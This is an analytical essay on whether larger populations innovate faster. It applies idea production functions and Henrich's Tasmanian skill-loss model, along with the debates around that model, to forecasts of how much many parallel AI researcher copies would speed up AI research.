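# Population size, innovation and the returns to many parallel AI researchers

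## The question and the quantities it depends on

Anthropologists and economists have long asked whether larger populations produce more new technology. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how people copy, alter and pass on techniques and customs, usually express the idea as the population-size hypothesis, which is that larger populations gain and keep more complex technology than smaller ones. Economists have a related view of modern research, that more scientists and engineers find more ideas. Both ideas are useful for forecasting artificial intelligence, because AI companies want to automate AI research and a company that owns a trained model can run as many copies of it as its computers allow.

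Some people infer from this that because larger human populations innovate more, and AI will supply a huge population of researchers, AI research will speed up accordingly. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel put nearly this argument to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, asking what would happen if billions of AIs could communicate with one another at once. Henrich saw great potential but said he had no strong opinion. He noted that many human innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and that wars, pandemics and bad weather keep presenting societies with new problems. He worried that a very homogeneous population of AIs might get too little of this. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the case more confidently. It attributes each earlier leap in intelligence to a new form of social organisation, where others have credited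 better individual brains, and predicts that AI will follow the same course. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a network scientist's blog post, describes the idea that collectives of agents will become superintelligent as one of the AI industry's favourite narratives.

The direction of each step in the argument is plausible, but the conclusion depends mostly on the quantities involved. Larger populations innovate more whether doubling a population doubles its inventions or adds only three per cent. A huge population of AI researchers could mean ten thousand or ten billion, each doing the work of an expert or a small fraction of it. "Accordingly" stands for an unstated function relating the number of researchers to the speed of progress. Depending on which plausible function is used, a thousandfold increase in researchers could make progress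 sixteen times faster or a thousand times faster.

### How many AI researchers

Forecasters expect large numbers of copies because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the same computers can run a great many copies. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the nonprofit research group Forethought, estimated that the hardware needed to train a leading model at that time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

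How many times larger this is than today's workforce depends on which researchers one counts. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, put the number of top researchers behind the biggest current innovations at perhaps only "double digits". Forethought estimated that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some form of AI software research. Five million copies would be roughly a hundred thousand times the first group and perhaps ten or twenty times the second.

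Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extrapolate further in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Each year, better chips raise the computation that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times, investment in hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Together these multiply effective compute by a little over 11 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion, so a company could run ten billion AI instances for every one it runs now, which is more than the number of people alive.

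These totals need to be reduced. Forethought allows that the first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would equal only a few thousand experts. Genewein and colleagues add that much useful work may require larger models, which cost more to run, and that experiments and simulations will compete for the same chips. Still, large groups of agents already exist. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) say that around 10,000 agents worked concurrently in the group that produced OpenAI's final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also warn that communication overhead and duplicated work can offset the benefit of having so many agents.

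### The idea production function

Economists convert research effort into progress with an idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate the version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology. For AI software, it might be how much a fixed amount of computation can accomplish. R is current research effort, which economists often measure by the number of researchers, and c is a scaling constant. The parallel exponent, λ, determines how strongly the rate of progress responds to effort. The difficulty exponent, β, determines how much harder the next proportional advance becomes as technology improves. If β were zero, a team of constant size would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. If β were 1, each doubling of A would halve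 the growth rate that team could achieve.

Suppose a field doubles its researchers overnight, before A has had time to change. The last term stays the same, so the rate rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is 2 at λ = 1, 1.62 at λ = 0.7 and 1.32 at λ = 0.4. The choice of λ matters more for the much larger increases that AI forecasters have in mind.

| Researchers multiplied by | Rate multiplied by, at λ = 1 | at λ = 0.7 | at λ = 0.4 |
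|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.62 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 15,800 | 251 |

Output per head can fall while total output rises. At λ = 0.4, doubling the workforce produces 32 per cent more progress, but each member contributes 34 per cent less. After a thousandfold increase, progress is sixteen times as fast and each researcher contributes 1.6 per cent of the original amount. The difficulty exponent also lowers output per head, even if the team never grows. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* repeats the figure that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes 18 times the research input it took in 1971. Total progress held up while progress per unit of research fell by about 94 per cent. That fall matters to an employer who pays human salaries, but total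 progress matters more for forecasting the speed of AI research with cheap copies.

The usual reason for setting λ below 1 is duplicated work, or "stepping on toes". Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. Doubling all the labour, machines and land used to make ordinary goods at least doubles output, because the producer can do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because two teams may find the same algorithm, and the second discovery adds almost nothing.

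If a field has a hundred experiments worth running this month and each researcher picks one at random without talking to the others, ten researchers will on average cover between nine and ten different experiments. A hundred will cover 63, and a thousand will cover practically all hundred. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies useful output by 6.6, as if λ were 0.82, and the second multiplies it by only 1.6, as if λ were 0.2. If the researchers instead share a list and cross off what others have taken, a hundred of them will cover all hundred experiments, and a thousand can do no better.

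So λ depends partly on how researchers organise themselves, and an exponent measured between ten and a hundred researchers may be far too high for a thousand. Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, objects on similar grounds to the formula itself, because it allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if R is large enough. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because somebody has to find, install and test the improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds a parallelization ceiling, the most research effort that a field can use productively at once with its current tools and organisation. Better tools raise the ceiling, but Trammell says researchers have barely studied how quickly this happens.

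If effort and technology both grow at steady rates over longer periods, the two terms in the formula must offset each other, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio of technology growth to effort growth is then λ/β, the returns parameter r. This ratio is easier to estimate from historical records than either exponent alone, and in the simplest models it determines whether fully automated research keeps accelerating. But r alone does not determine how much the rate of progress initially jumps when the number of researchers suddenly increases. An r of 1.5 could come from λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, or from λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2. A sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would multiply the rate of progress by about 500 in the first case and by 8 in the second.

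Estimating any of these parameters is hard. For a chess program, as Erdil and colleagues explain, R might be the handful of people who work on the leading engines or everyone worldwide who writes game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one. Faster computers and discoveries in neighbouring fields may also explain some of the progress attributed to the number of researchers. On the output side, economists usually infer the level of technology from another model, so that model's errors carry over. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort fits the record significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Since hardly anyone believes that assumption, this result suggests that the data are weak.

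The form of the equation is an assumption. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival family of models in which a larger population develops a wider range of goods, so research effort per good and the growth rate stay the same regardless of population size. Research effort seems less likely to be spread out this way inside an AI company, which can assign its whole artificial workforce to a single product, but steady growth alongside a growing research population still has more than one possible explanation.

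### More researchers, faster researchers, better researchers

Forecasts often combine the number of AI researchers, their speed and their ability into one figure for research effort, but the three can have very different effects. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each person, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Counting this as 900 times the workforce would treat extra speed as if it were extra people. At λ = 0.4, 900 times as many people would make progress about 15 times as fast.

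Speed, however, multiplies the rate of research directly, because it adds no duplication. A company whose staff think 30 times as fast can do a month's thinking in a day, in the same order and with the same division of labour. The exponent applies only to the 30 copies, which contribute a factor of 3.9. Multiplying this by 30 for speed gives about 117, nearly eight times the figure from the calculation that lumped speed and copies together. This is an upper bound, because the thought experiment assumes that computing power for experiments grows only at its usual pace, and very fast researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

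Ability is harder to put into the formula. A better researcher may choose better experiments, which amounts to a larger c, or may have an idea that no number of weaker colleagues would reach. A group's results may also depend on how varied its members are. The AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* points out that AI researchers could match or beat every individual human and still do worse than a human group, because they think too much alike to find the best ideas. Trammell's example is that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects developers to overcome this in time, since they can change artificial networks far more freely than anyone can change a brain, and thinks AI teams should eventually become more varied than human ones.

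### The collective brain

Henrich's side of the argument comes from a different tradition and uses no production function. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that a society and its social networks act as a collective brain, with individuals roughly in the role of neurons. In their account, inventions come from lucky accidents, from combining ideas that different people held separately, and from small improvements to what others have made. Lone geniuses explain little of this process. At least 22 people had built incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, and Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus before each arrived at natural selection.

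Muthukrishna and Henrich name three factors that affect the rate of innovation. The first is sociality, the number of people from whom each person can learn, which rises with population and contact. The second is fidelity of transmission. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later restatement, defines this as the degree to which information survives being passed from one person to another. Language, teaching and writing all improve it. The third is variation in what learners end up doing. Most departures from a good technique make it worse, but if people choose carefully whom to copy, the few errors that improve it spread and the bad ones die out.

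Population size matters in this scheme only through the first lever, and only to the extent that people learn from one another. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked Henrich on Conversations with Tyler whether India evolves culturally faster than Denmark because it is larger, Henrich answered that the key is interconnectedness. He had just described the Polar Inuit, who lost valuable tools after they became cut off from other Inuit, though their brains were as large as ever. Some early AI results fit the same pattern. In all seven comparisons in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI agents that shared their experience and took specialised research roles produced programs for graphics chips that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time than those produced by agents exploring independently.

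However, too much contact can eliminate variation, because if everyone can see the current best solution, everyone may copy it. Muthukrishna and Henrich conclude that an intermediate degree of connection is probably best. They judge that real societies, which are far more sparsely connected than laboratory groups, are still below that level. Many copies of one model reading the same message board could well be above it.

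The collective brain argument also conflates a stock with a rate. In its central model, learners try to copy the most skilled person they can find and usually fall short. When more people try, it is more likely that someone will equal or surpass the original, so a larger population can sustain a higher level of skill. That level is cultural complexity, a stock of techniques. A population that has reached its level stops improving, whatever its size. Muthukrishna and Henrich extend the model to innovation "by corollary". This step is sound for a population whose size or contact is increasing, because the level it can sustain is rising, but a large population that has stayed the same size for a thousand years might invent nothing.

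The economists' formula also distinguishes the level of technology from its growth rate, even though it assumes that nobody forgets anything. Suppose two isolated populations of constant size both start from almost nothing, and one has twice the research effort of the other. After time t, each has technology A = (β × c × R^λ × t)^(1/β), so the larger population always has 2^r times the technology of the smaller. But technology grows at the same rate in both, 1/(β × t), which doesn't depend on R, because the larger population has moved on to harder problems. We could therefore use a count of tools in the two places to learn about r, but not about λ separately.

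Muthukrishna and Henrich cite some evidence on rates. The number of new patents in a city rises more than in proportion to its population, as if the exponent were above 1. But so does the number of inventors, so some of the excess comes from large cities having a greater share of inventive people. Such evidence is scarce. *Not by transmission alone* distinguishes invention, making something new, from innovation, its spread through a society, and observes that most research on cultural evolution has dealt with transmission and selection. That emphasis makes sense for a small band of hunters, for whom preserving a difficult technique is an achievement. An AI company can copy its models' code and memory without loss, as Genewein and colleagues note, so it would want a million researchers for their inventions.

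## Tasmania and the model of skill loss in small populations

The best-known argument that a population can be too small to keep its technology concerns Tasmania, an island about 200 kilometres south of mainland Australia. People walked there roughly 34,000 years ago over land that now lies under the Bass Strait. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, and they remained isolated until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. The economist Michael Kremer cited this isolation in an argument about population and growth. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) used it to illustrate a mathematical model of how skills decay. That model became one of the two most influential models behind the population-size hypothesis.

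### The Tasmanian record

The whole Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items when Europeans described it. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more, including barbed fishing spears, spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Henrich lists bone tools, warm clothing, fishhooks, traps, nets, boomerangs and any tool with a handle among the things the Tasmanians had lost or never developed.

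Showing that Tasmanians lost a tool requires evidence that they once had it, and that evidence is good only for bone tools. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. The evidence that Tasmanians once had warmer clothing is indirect. Some of the bone tools were probably used to sew skins, and the islanders' ancestors had lived there through an ice age. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore a wallaby skin over their shoulders and greased the rest of their bodies.

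Fishing is the most striking and most disputed of the supposed losses. By one estimate, fish supplied about 21 per cent of the meat that Tasmanians ate between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago. By 3,800 years ago fish bones had disappeared from sites across the island, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused fish with disgust. But the archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones do not, and that the model does not depend on fishing anyway. An older claim, that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire, has weaker support, and Henrich treats it as uncertain at best.

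Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept only one loss as proven, that of the bone point. They also doubt that it was difficult to make, since the maker only had to fracture a long bone and rub the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians were weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre and making shell necklaces long after they gave up bone points, and all of these skills look harder. If the harder skills survived and an easier one vanished, a shortage of skilled people to copy is a poor explanation. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy but Henrich describes as crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming beside them.

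Other archaeologists have suggested that the Tasmanians gave these things up because they were no longer worth the trouble. Seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish, and grease may have kept out the wet better than clothes. In response, Henrich points to the Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder maritime climate and also depended on seals, birds and shellfish. They fished with lines, nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and moccasins, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven different tools. A cold, wet coast evidently doesn't make such equipment useless. Henrich (2006) adds in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* that the most complex Tasmanian food-getting tools had 7 parts in total, when about 27 would be expected from the island's temperature.

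These comparisons are good evidence against blaming the climate for Tasmania's small toolkit. They are weaker evidence that population was the cause, because the Fuegians, who were at least twice as numerous and in contact with the peoples to their north, also differed from the Tasmanians in many other ways. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, their reply to Vaesen and colleagues, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on one example. That is fair to the theory, but it means that the Tasmanian record, which shows an unusually small toolkit and one clear loss, illustrates the model and does little to test it.

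### How the model works

Henrich's is the copying model on which the collective brain argument later relied. Take a skill such as net-making, and give each of N people a score z for how well they do it. In every generation all the learners copy the best net-maker. The commonest result is worse than the original by an amount a, and the results scatter around that point with a width b, so a few learners surpass the person they copied. (Henrich's symbols are α and β, but β already stands for the difficulty exponent.)

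Henrich starts from the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology that divides any change in a population's average into two parts, one from whom people copy and one from what goes wrong in the copying. When everyone copies the best person, it becomes:

change in mean skill = (best score − mean score) + average copying error

To put numbers on the two parts, Henrich assumes that scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The mean of this curve lies 0.577b above its peak. The best of N draws lies, on average, b(0.577 + ln N) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting one from the other, the best person is ahead of the mean by b × ln N. The average copy differs from the original by −a + 0.577b, a loss slightly smaller than a because the long upper tail pulls the average up. Adding the two parts gives the model's central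 result:

change in mean skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Errors therefore have two opposite effects. A larger a lowers skill, while a larger b raises it, because when attempts vary more, the best person for the next generation to copy is more skilled. Population size affects skill only by changing how skilled that best person is.

Population size enters the model as a logarithm because exceptional results get rarer so quickly. In the upper tail of a Gumbel curve, the chance of reaching a score falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time the score rises by b. A population therefore has to be about 2.7 times as large for its expected best score to rise by b. Doubling the population adds 0.69b, whether it grows from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million.

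Setting the change to zero gives the critical population, the number of learners at which a skill neither improves nor decays:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

For a skill with a/b = 7, the required population is e^6.423, or about 616. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies that number by 2.7, so slightly harder skills to copy need much larger populations. The table shows how four skills change, in units of b, when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

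| a/b | Critical population | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

The same fall in population slows the improvement of the two easier skills and causes the third, which had been improving, to decline. Henrich uses this to explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer over the same millennia that bone tools declined. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich excludes children, the sex that did not practise a given craft, and people too old to learn new methods, and estimates N at about 800, enough to sustain skills with a/b up to 7.3. Before the sea rose, the pool would have included people on what is now the mainland.

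The model also explains why lost tools might stay lost. Under a rival theory, cultural drift, small populations lose techniques by chance, for example when the only two people who can make a canoe die in the same winter. Henrich objects that people should then reinvent useful techniques and spread them again, but in Tasmania they apparently didn't for more than three thousand years. In the copying model, a talented individual may invent a good bone tool many times over, but the pupils copy it badly, none is good enough to make up for the lost skill, and the tool disappears again before it leaves any trace for archaeologists.

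If a and b are fixed, the equation implies that skill rises or falls forever at a constant rate. To get a stable level of technology, one has to assume that more advanced techniques are harder to copy, so that a/b rises with skill. Skill then rises until a/b reaches 0.577 + ln N, where it levels off. This stable level is the cultural complexity that the previous section contrasted with a rate of innovation. A tenfold larger population can sustain an a/b that is higher by 2.3.

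The model also predicts a faster decline than the one seen in Tasmania. At a/b = 8 and N = 1,000, the average falls by about half of b per generation. The best person starts 6.9b ahead of the average, so after 14 generations, or about 350 years, the best craftsman on the island would be no better than an average one had been at the start. Bone tools took thousands of years to dwindle. The model can allow for a slower decline if the population was only a few per cent below the critical number, if a fell as people switched to simpler designs, or if the pool of learners shrank slowly. The last is possible because the sea took another six or seven thousand years to reduce the island to its present size. Because the model can fit the timing in so many ways, the timing is not much evidence for it.

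The logarithm is the most important part of the model for AI forecasters. If z measures the logarithm of technology, its change per generation can be treated as a growth rate. For a skill with a/b = 7, going from a thousand learners to a million would then make progress about 15 times as fast, which is what the economists' formula gives for a thousandfold increase at λ = 0.4. Going from a million to a billion would less than double the rate, as if λ were 0.1, so no single exponent describes the returns to population in this model.

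### Adding migration and density

In Henrich's model, N is the number of people who can learn from one another, but for most of prehistory people lived in small, scattered groups. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) added such groups to the model in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*. They wanted to explain why art, ornaments, musical instruments and finer tools appear together in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, although people with modern anatomy had by then existed for well over 100,000 years. A late genetic improvement in the human brain does not easily explain this, because many of the same things had appeared in southern Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, vanished, and then returned.

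In Powell and colleagues' simulation, each learner first copies a parent, with the usual losses. The learner may then try to copy a more skilled adult, and is more likely to choose one who is far more skilled. People also move between groups, mostly nearby ones. The researchers ran each version for 100 generations and averaged 100 runs. Adding groups raised the level of skill until there were about 50 of them, after which more groups made little difference. Beyond that, the level of skill depended on how densely the groups were packed and how far people moved. When one half of the simulated world was ten times as dense as the other, the denser half kept a higher level of skill even though people could cross the border. A tenfold difference in how far people travelled had a similar effect.

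Migration helps in this model because it gives learners access to more skilled people to copy. It increases the effective size of each group, especially for skills that are harder to copy. So two populations of equal size can sustain different technologies if their rates of migration differ, and a population that grows only by adding distant groups may gain nothing.

Powell and colleagues compared the model with genetic estimates of ancient populations. These estimates are of effective population, the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity, which is usually far below the true headcount. Europe's effective population 45,000 years ago was about 2,900, or one person per 3,000 square kilometres. Sub-Saharan Africa reached that density about 101,000 years ago, not long before the first modern-looking artefacts appeared there. The Middle East and North Africa reached it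 about 40,000 years ago, also close to the archaeological date. But southern Asia reached it some 20,000 years before such artefacts appeared there, and the gap in northern and central Asia is nearly as long. The estimates also show no fall in the African population when the African artefacts disappear.

The fit is weak evidence because the 95 per cent interval for the European figure runs from 280 to nearly 16,000, and a threshold that uncertain could match almost any date. Vaesen and colleagues point to newer genetic estimates in which Europe's population was at a historic low when the new culture appeared, and Africa's was shrinking during its transition. Henrich and colleagues respond that all such methods fail to distinguish a change in population size from a change in how much groups mix. If they are right, genetic evidence can neither refute the model nor support it, so the African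 and Middle Eastern matches do not count in its favour.

### Whom people copy

The model assumes that learners always identify and copy the most skilled person in the whole population, which nobody can do. Dwight Read, an anthropologist who published the first long critique of the model in 2006, objected to this assumption, and Vaesen and colleagues repeated the objection ten years later. Henrich defended the assumption as conservative, because if skills decay in small populations even when learners choose perfectly, they will decay more readily when learners choose badly.

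That defence supports the claim that small populations lose skills, but not the claim that large ones are protected. The protection comes from the ln N term, which is in the model only because learners pick the best of N people to learn from. Without that choice, skill is lost at the same rate whatever the population size. The defence also doesn't help Powell and colleagues, who wanted to explain a gain in skill. As Vaesen (2012) points out in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, the conservative choice for explaining a gain would be an assumption that makes progress difficult. Vaesen reran their model with learners who chose their second teacher at random, and again with learners who preferred teachers of typical skill. In both cases the effect of population size disappeared.

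Vaesen and colleagues argue that such learners are more realistic. They cite several studies of small-scale societies in which children learn crafts mainly from their parents, and population size has no effect in their own simulations when parents are the only teachers. The parents' share of transmission is disputed, and the estimates Henrich collected in 2004 ranged from about 5 to 80 per cent.

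Henrich and colleagues reply that learners need to copy the best person only some of the time. The 2004 paper already included a version in which learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by p, so skill changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same for any p above zero. They add that many of the studies of parental teaching describe two stages, in which children learn from a parent and later switch to somebody better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

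The mathematics of this reply has a gap. When p is zero, the equation gives no change, so it treats copying from parents as losing no skill, although copying from an expert does. If both kinds of copying lose skill equally, Henrich's conclusion still holds, but the critical population is higher. For a skill with a/b = 7, the p × N learners who copy the best person can maintain the top level by themselves if there are at least 616 of them. If one learner in five copies the best person, a population of about 3,100 is therefore enough.

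Olivier Morin, who studies cultural transmission, also sided with Henrich on this point when he discussed the exchange in ICCI's online journal club (*Article for December*, 2016). It would be strange if people ignored how well a technique works when choosing whom to learn it from. The model needs only some learners to seek out better teachers, so the objection doesn't refute it, but it does limit how large the effect can be. If each learner can compare only ten people, the gain from choosing among them in one generation is b × ln 10, whether those ten live in a band of fifty or a nation of fifty million. In a later model by Kobayashi and Aoki, which Henrich and colleagues cite in their defence, the number of people each learner can observe and the total population both affect the outcome.

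### How the errors are distributed

Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien suggested that the effect of population might be an artefact of the Gumbel curve, whose upper tail is fat enough to produce very gifted people fairly often. Henrich had also tried a logistic distribution and got almost identical results, but its upper tail thins out at the same rate. Vaesen substituted a normal distribution with the same spread and found an effect in the same direction, but smaller. In a Gumbel population, the best of 100 people is 4.6b ahead of the average, the best of 1,000 is 6.9b ahead and the best of 10,000 is 9.2b ahead. In a normal population with equal spread, the leads are 3.2b, 4.2b and 4.9b. Vaesen concluded that above about 500 people a normal population would suffer only marginally from losing members, though Henrich's account of Tasmania could still stand.

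Henrich and colleagues defend the Gumbel curve by arguing that repeatedly selecting the highest value from a group tends to produce one. This is true of the selected values. But in Henrich's model everybody copies the same person, so the spread of skill in each generation is the spread of that generation's copying errors, and choosing the best teacher doesn't make those errors follow a Gumbel curve. Vaesen says the shape of their distribution is an open empirical question.

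The assumed distribution of errors makes a moderate difference in a comparison between 800 Tasmanians and a few thousand, but it could determine the answer in an extrapolation to millions. If errors are normally distributed, the benefit of a larger population grows even more slowly than the logarithm of its size. If the distribution has a much fatter tail than the Gumbel, a rare attempt is better by an enormous margin, and the best of N attempts can grow as a power of N. A very large population would then be far more beneficial than Henrich's equation implies.

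### Whether a skill has a fixed difficulty

Read's own explanation of simple toolkits was economic. Skills take practice, and people may sensibly settle for a cruder tool when a better one would take too long to master. Henrich asked how a Tasmanian who had never seen a boomerang could know how much practice it would take to learn to throw one. People usually discover which skills are worthwhile by seeing who is successful and copying them, so explaining their choices again requires a model of social learning. This is a good objection to a theory of perfectly informed toolmakers, but it does not show that a is fixed. Vaesen and colleagues argue that it is not, because practice improves performance and a population that has lost its most gifted members can compensate by training longer.

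The equation makes this objection stronger than either side noted. Because the critical population depends exponentially on a/b, small improvements in learning offset large losses of people. If longer practice or better teaching cut a by a tenth, from 7b to 6.3b, the critical population would fall from 616 to 306, so a society of 616 could lose half its people and keep the skill.

Henrich's illustration of realistic values shows the same sensitivity. Read had objected that the model needs implausibly poor copying, with a at least four times b. Henrich replied with the example of an archery grandmaster who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom then score between 20 and 40. He takes a as 120 and b as 20, so a/b is 6. The best of the thousand should then score about 180, surpassing the grandmaster, whereas the best of a class of ten would score only 88. But with b = 20,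 only about 35 per cent of the novices would score between 20 and 40. For half of them to do so, b would have to be about 13, and then the best of the thousand would score around 130 and skill would decline. It is hard to guess b accurately enough to tell even whether skill would rise or fall.

Vaesen and colleagues also question whether declining skill leads to simpler tools. Suppose that an epidemic reduces a fishing people's skill with nets, so that they catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. They might switch to hand lines, as Henrich's account of Tasmania requires. Or they might keep using nets, since there are fewer people to feed, or store more food, or trade. In Henrich's defence, if the pool of learners stays too small, the catch will keep falling, to 80 and then 70, and the nets will eventually be worth less than the lines. But Vaesen and colleagues are right that when people switch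 depends on what else they can do, which the equation leaves out.

Jean-Baptiste André, another participant in the ICCI discussion, took this further by arguing that people learn a difficult craft when they expect to gain by it, and that a craftsman with more customers gains more. A small isolated society would then have simple technology even if everyone copied perfectly. This market-size explanation predicts many of the same facts as Henrich's, but it also predicts that people will keep their most useful crafts however hard they are to copy. That might be why the Tasmanians kept canoes and gave up bone points. Under this explanation, a small team with access to a large market could sustain very complex technology.

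Researchers in this debate define and measure complexity differently. In the theory, a complex tool is one that is hard to copy. Archaeologists usually measure complexity by counting a tool's parts, and other theorists look at how the parts depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, observe that definitions of complexity vary widely across models of population and culture. Vaesen and colleagues conclude from this work that when complexity means interdependence between parts, the population effect holds only in some conditions. Henrich and colleagues answer that the same simulations reproduce the 2004 result when learners copy the best, and that a different definition of complexity doesn't by itself make the theory wrong.

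They are right about the word, but a and b still have not been measured for real tools. Henrich hoped in 2004 that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. Without such estimates, it is too easy to infer that a lost tool must have been hard to copy and a surviving one easy, and the dispute over whether bone points were harder to make than baskets rests on each side's impression. In his rejoinder, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read accepts the mathematics but argues that Henrich makes an invalid assumption when he applies it to hunter-gatherers' tools, which is a reasonable verdict for Tasmania.

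### Other models and other curves

Henrich and colleagues complain that their critics attacked two old papers and ignored more than ten other models that reach similar conclusions in different ways. In one, by Laurent Lehmann and colleagues, skills are separate items that people either have or lack. Larger populations keep more of them, even if everyone copies parents or strangers at random, because an item known to many people is less likely to be lost by chance. In another, by Alex Mesoudi, people have limited time to learn, and complexity still rises with population. The agreement among these models is good evidence that the direction of the effect does not depend on Henrich's particular assumptions. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because in many of the models the effect appears only under some conditions.

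Whether the model of skill loss applies depends partly on the kind of culture being passed on. In the ICCI discussion, Alberto Acerbi reported finding no link between population size and complexity in folktales. A listener who forgets part of a good story can replace it with something equally memorable, so errors do not accumulate as they would when people copy a net badly.

The shape of the curve also differs between models. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) simulates populations that invent new tools by combining old ones. The number of tools rises as a polynomial in population size, so a small change in population has a disproportionately large effect on the toolkit. In Henrich's model, doubling the population adds a small fixed amount to the quality of a single skill. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities, and the number of tools grows faster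 because every new tool can be combined with all the existing ones. A forecaster who wanted to borrow a curve from cultural evolution would first have to decide whether AI research is more like perfecting one technique or combining many.

More recent work has shown that population size is ambiguous. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) applies the geneticists' concept of effective size to culture. When many people learn from one teacher, effective size falls substantially, because nobody copies most people's versions. Networks with a few highly connected hubs also lower it, while "small-world" networks, in which mostly local ties are joined by a few long-distance ones, tend to raise it. Migration, as the study defines it, does not raise effective size, which seems to contradict Powell and colleagues.

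The contradiction comes from using one name for two quantities. The geneticists' effective size measures how strongly chance affects which variants survive, while Henrich's N is the number of attempts from which the next generation can choose the best. In Henrich's model everyone copies a single person, so the geneticists' effective size would be close to one, while N could be a thousand. The population draws on every member's attempt to find the best version of a skill, but discards all the other versions in each generation.

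Division of labour complicates the count again. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) models populations that divide into guilds, each with its own tools. Because guilds don't duplicate one another's knowledge, the population can hold more techniques, but it also loses them more easily, because fewer people know each one. Henrich's equation roughly implies that if 1,000 people who all practise every craft split into ten guilds of 100, the hardest skill they can sustain falls from an a/b of 7.5 to 5.2. Specialists would have to reduce their copying losses by about 30 per cent to make up the difference, which they might well do, since each has only one craft to practise.

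## Toolkits and population size across traditional societies

Evidence from a single island cannot show whether population size affects technology, so anthropologists have compared toolkits across many societies. Most use a method that the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt devised in the 1970s. Oswalt counted the tools that people use directly to get food, and then the distinct kinds of parts in those tools, which he called technounits. In two Pacific examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one technounit and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

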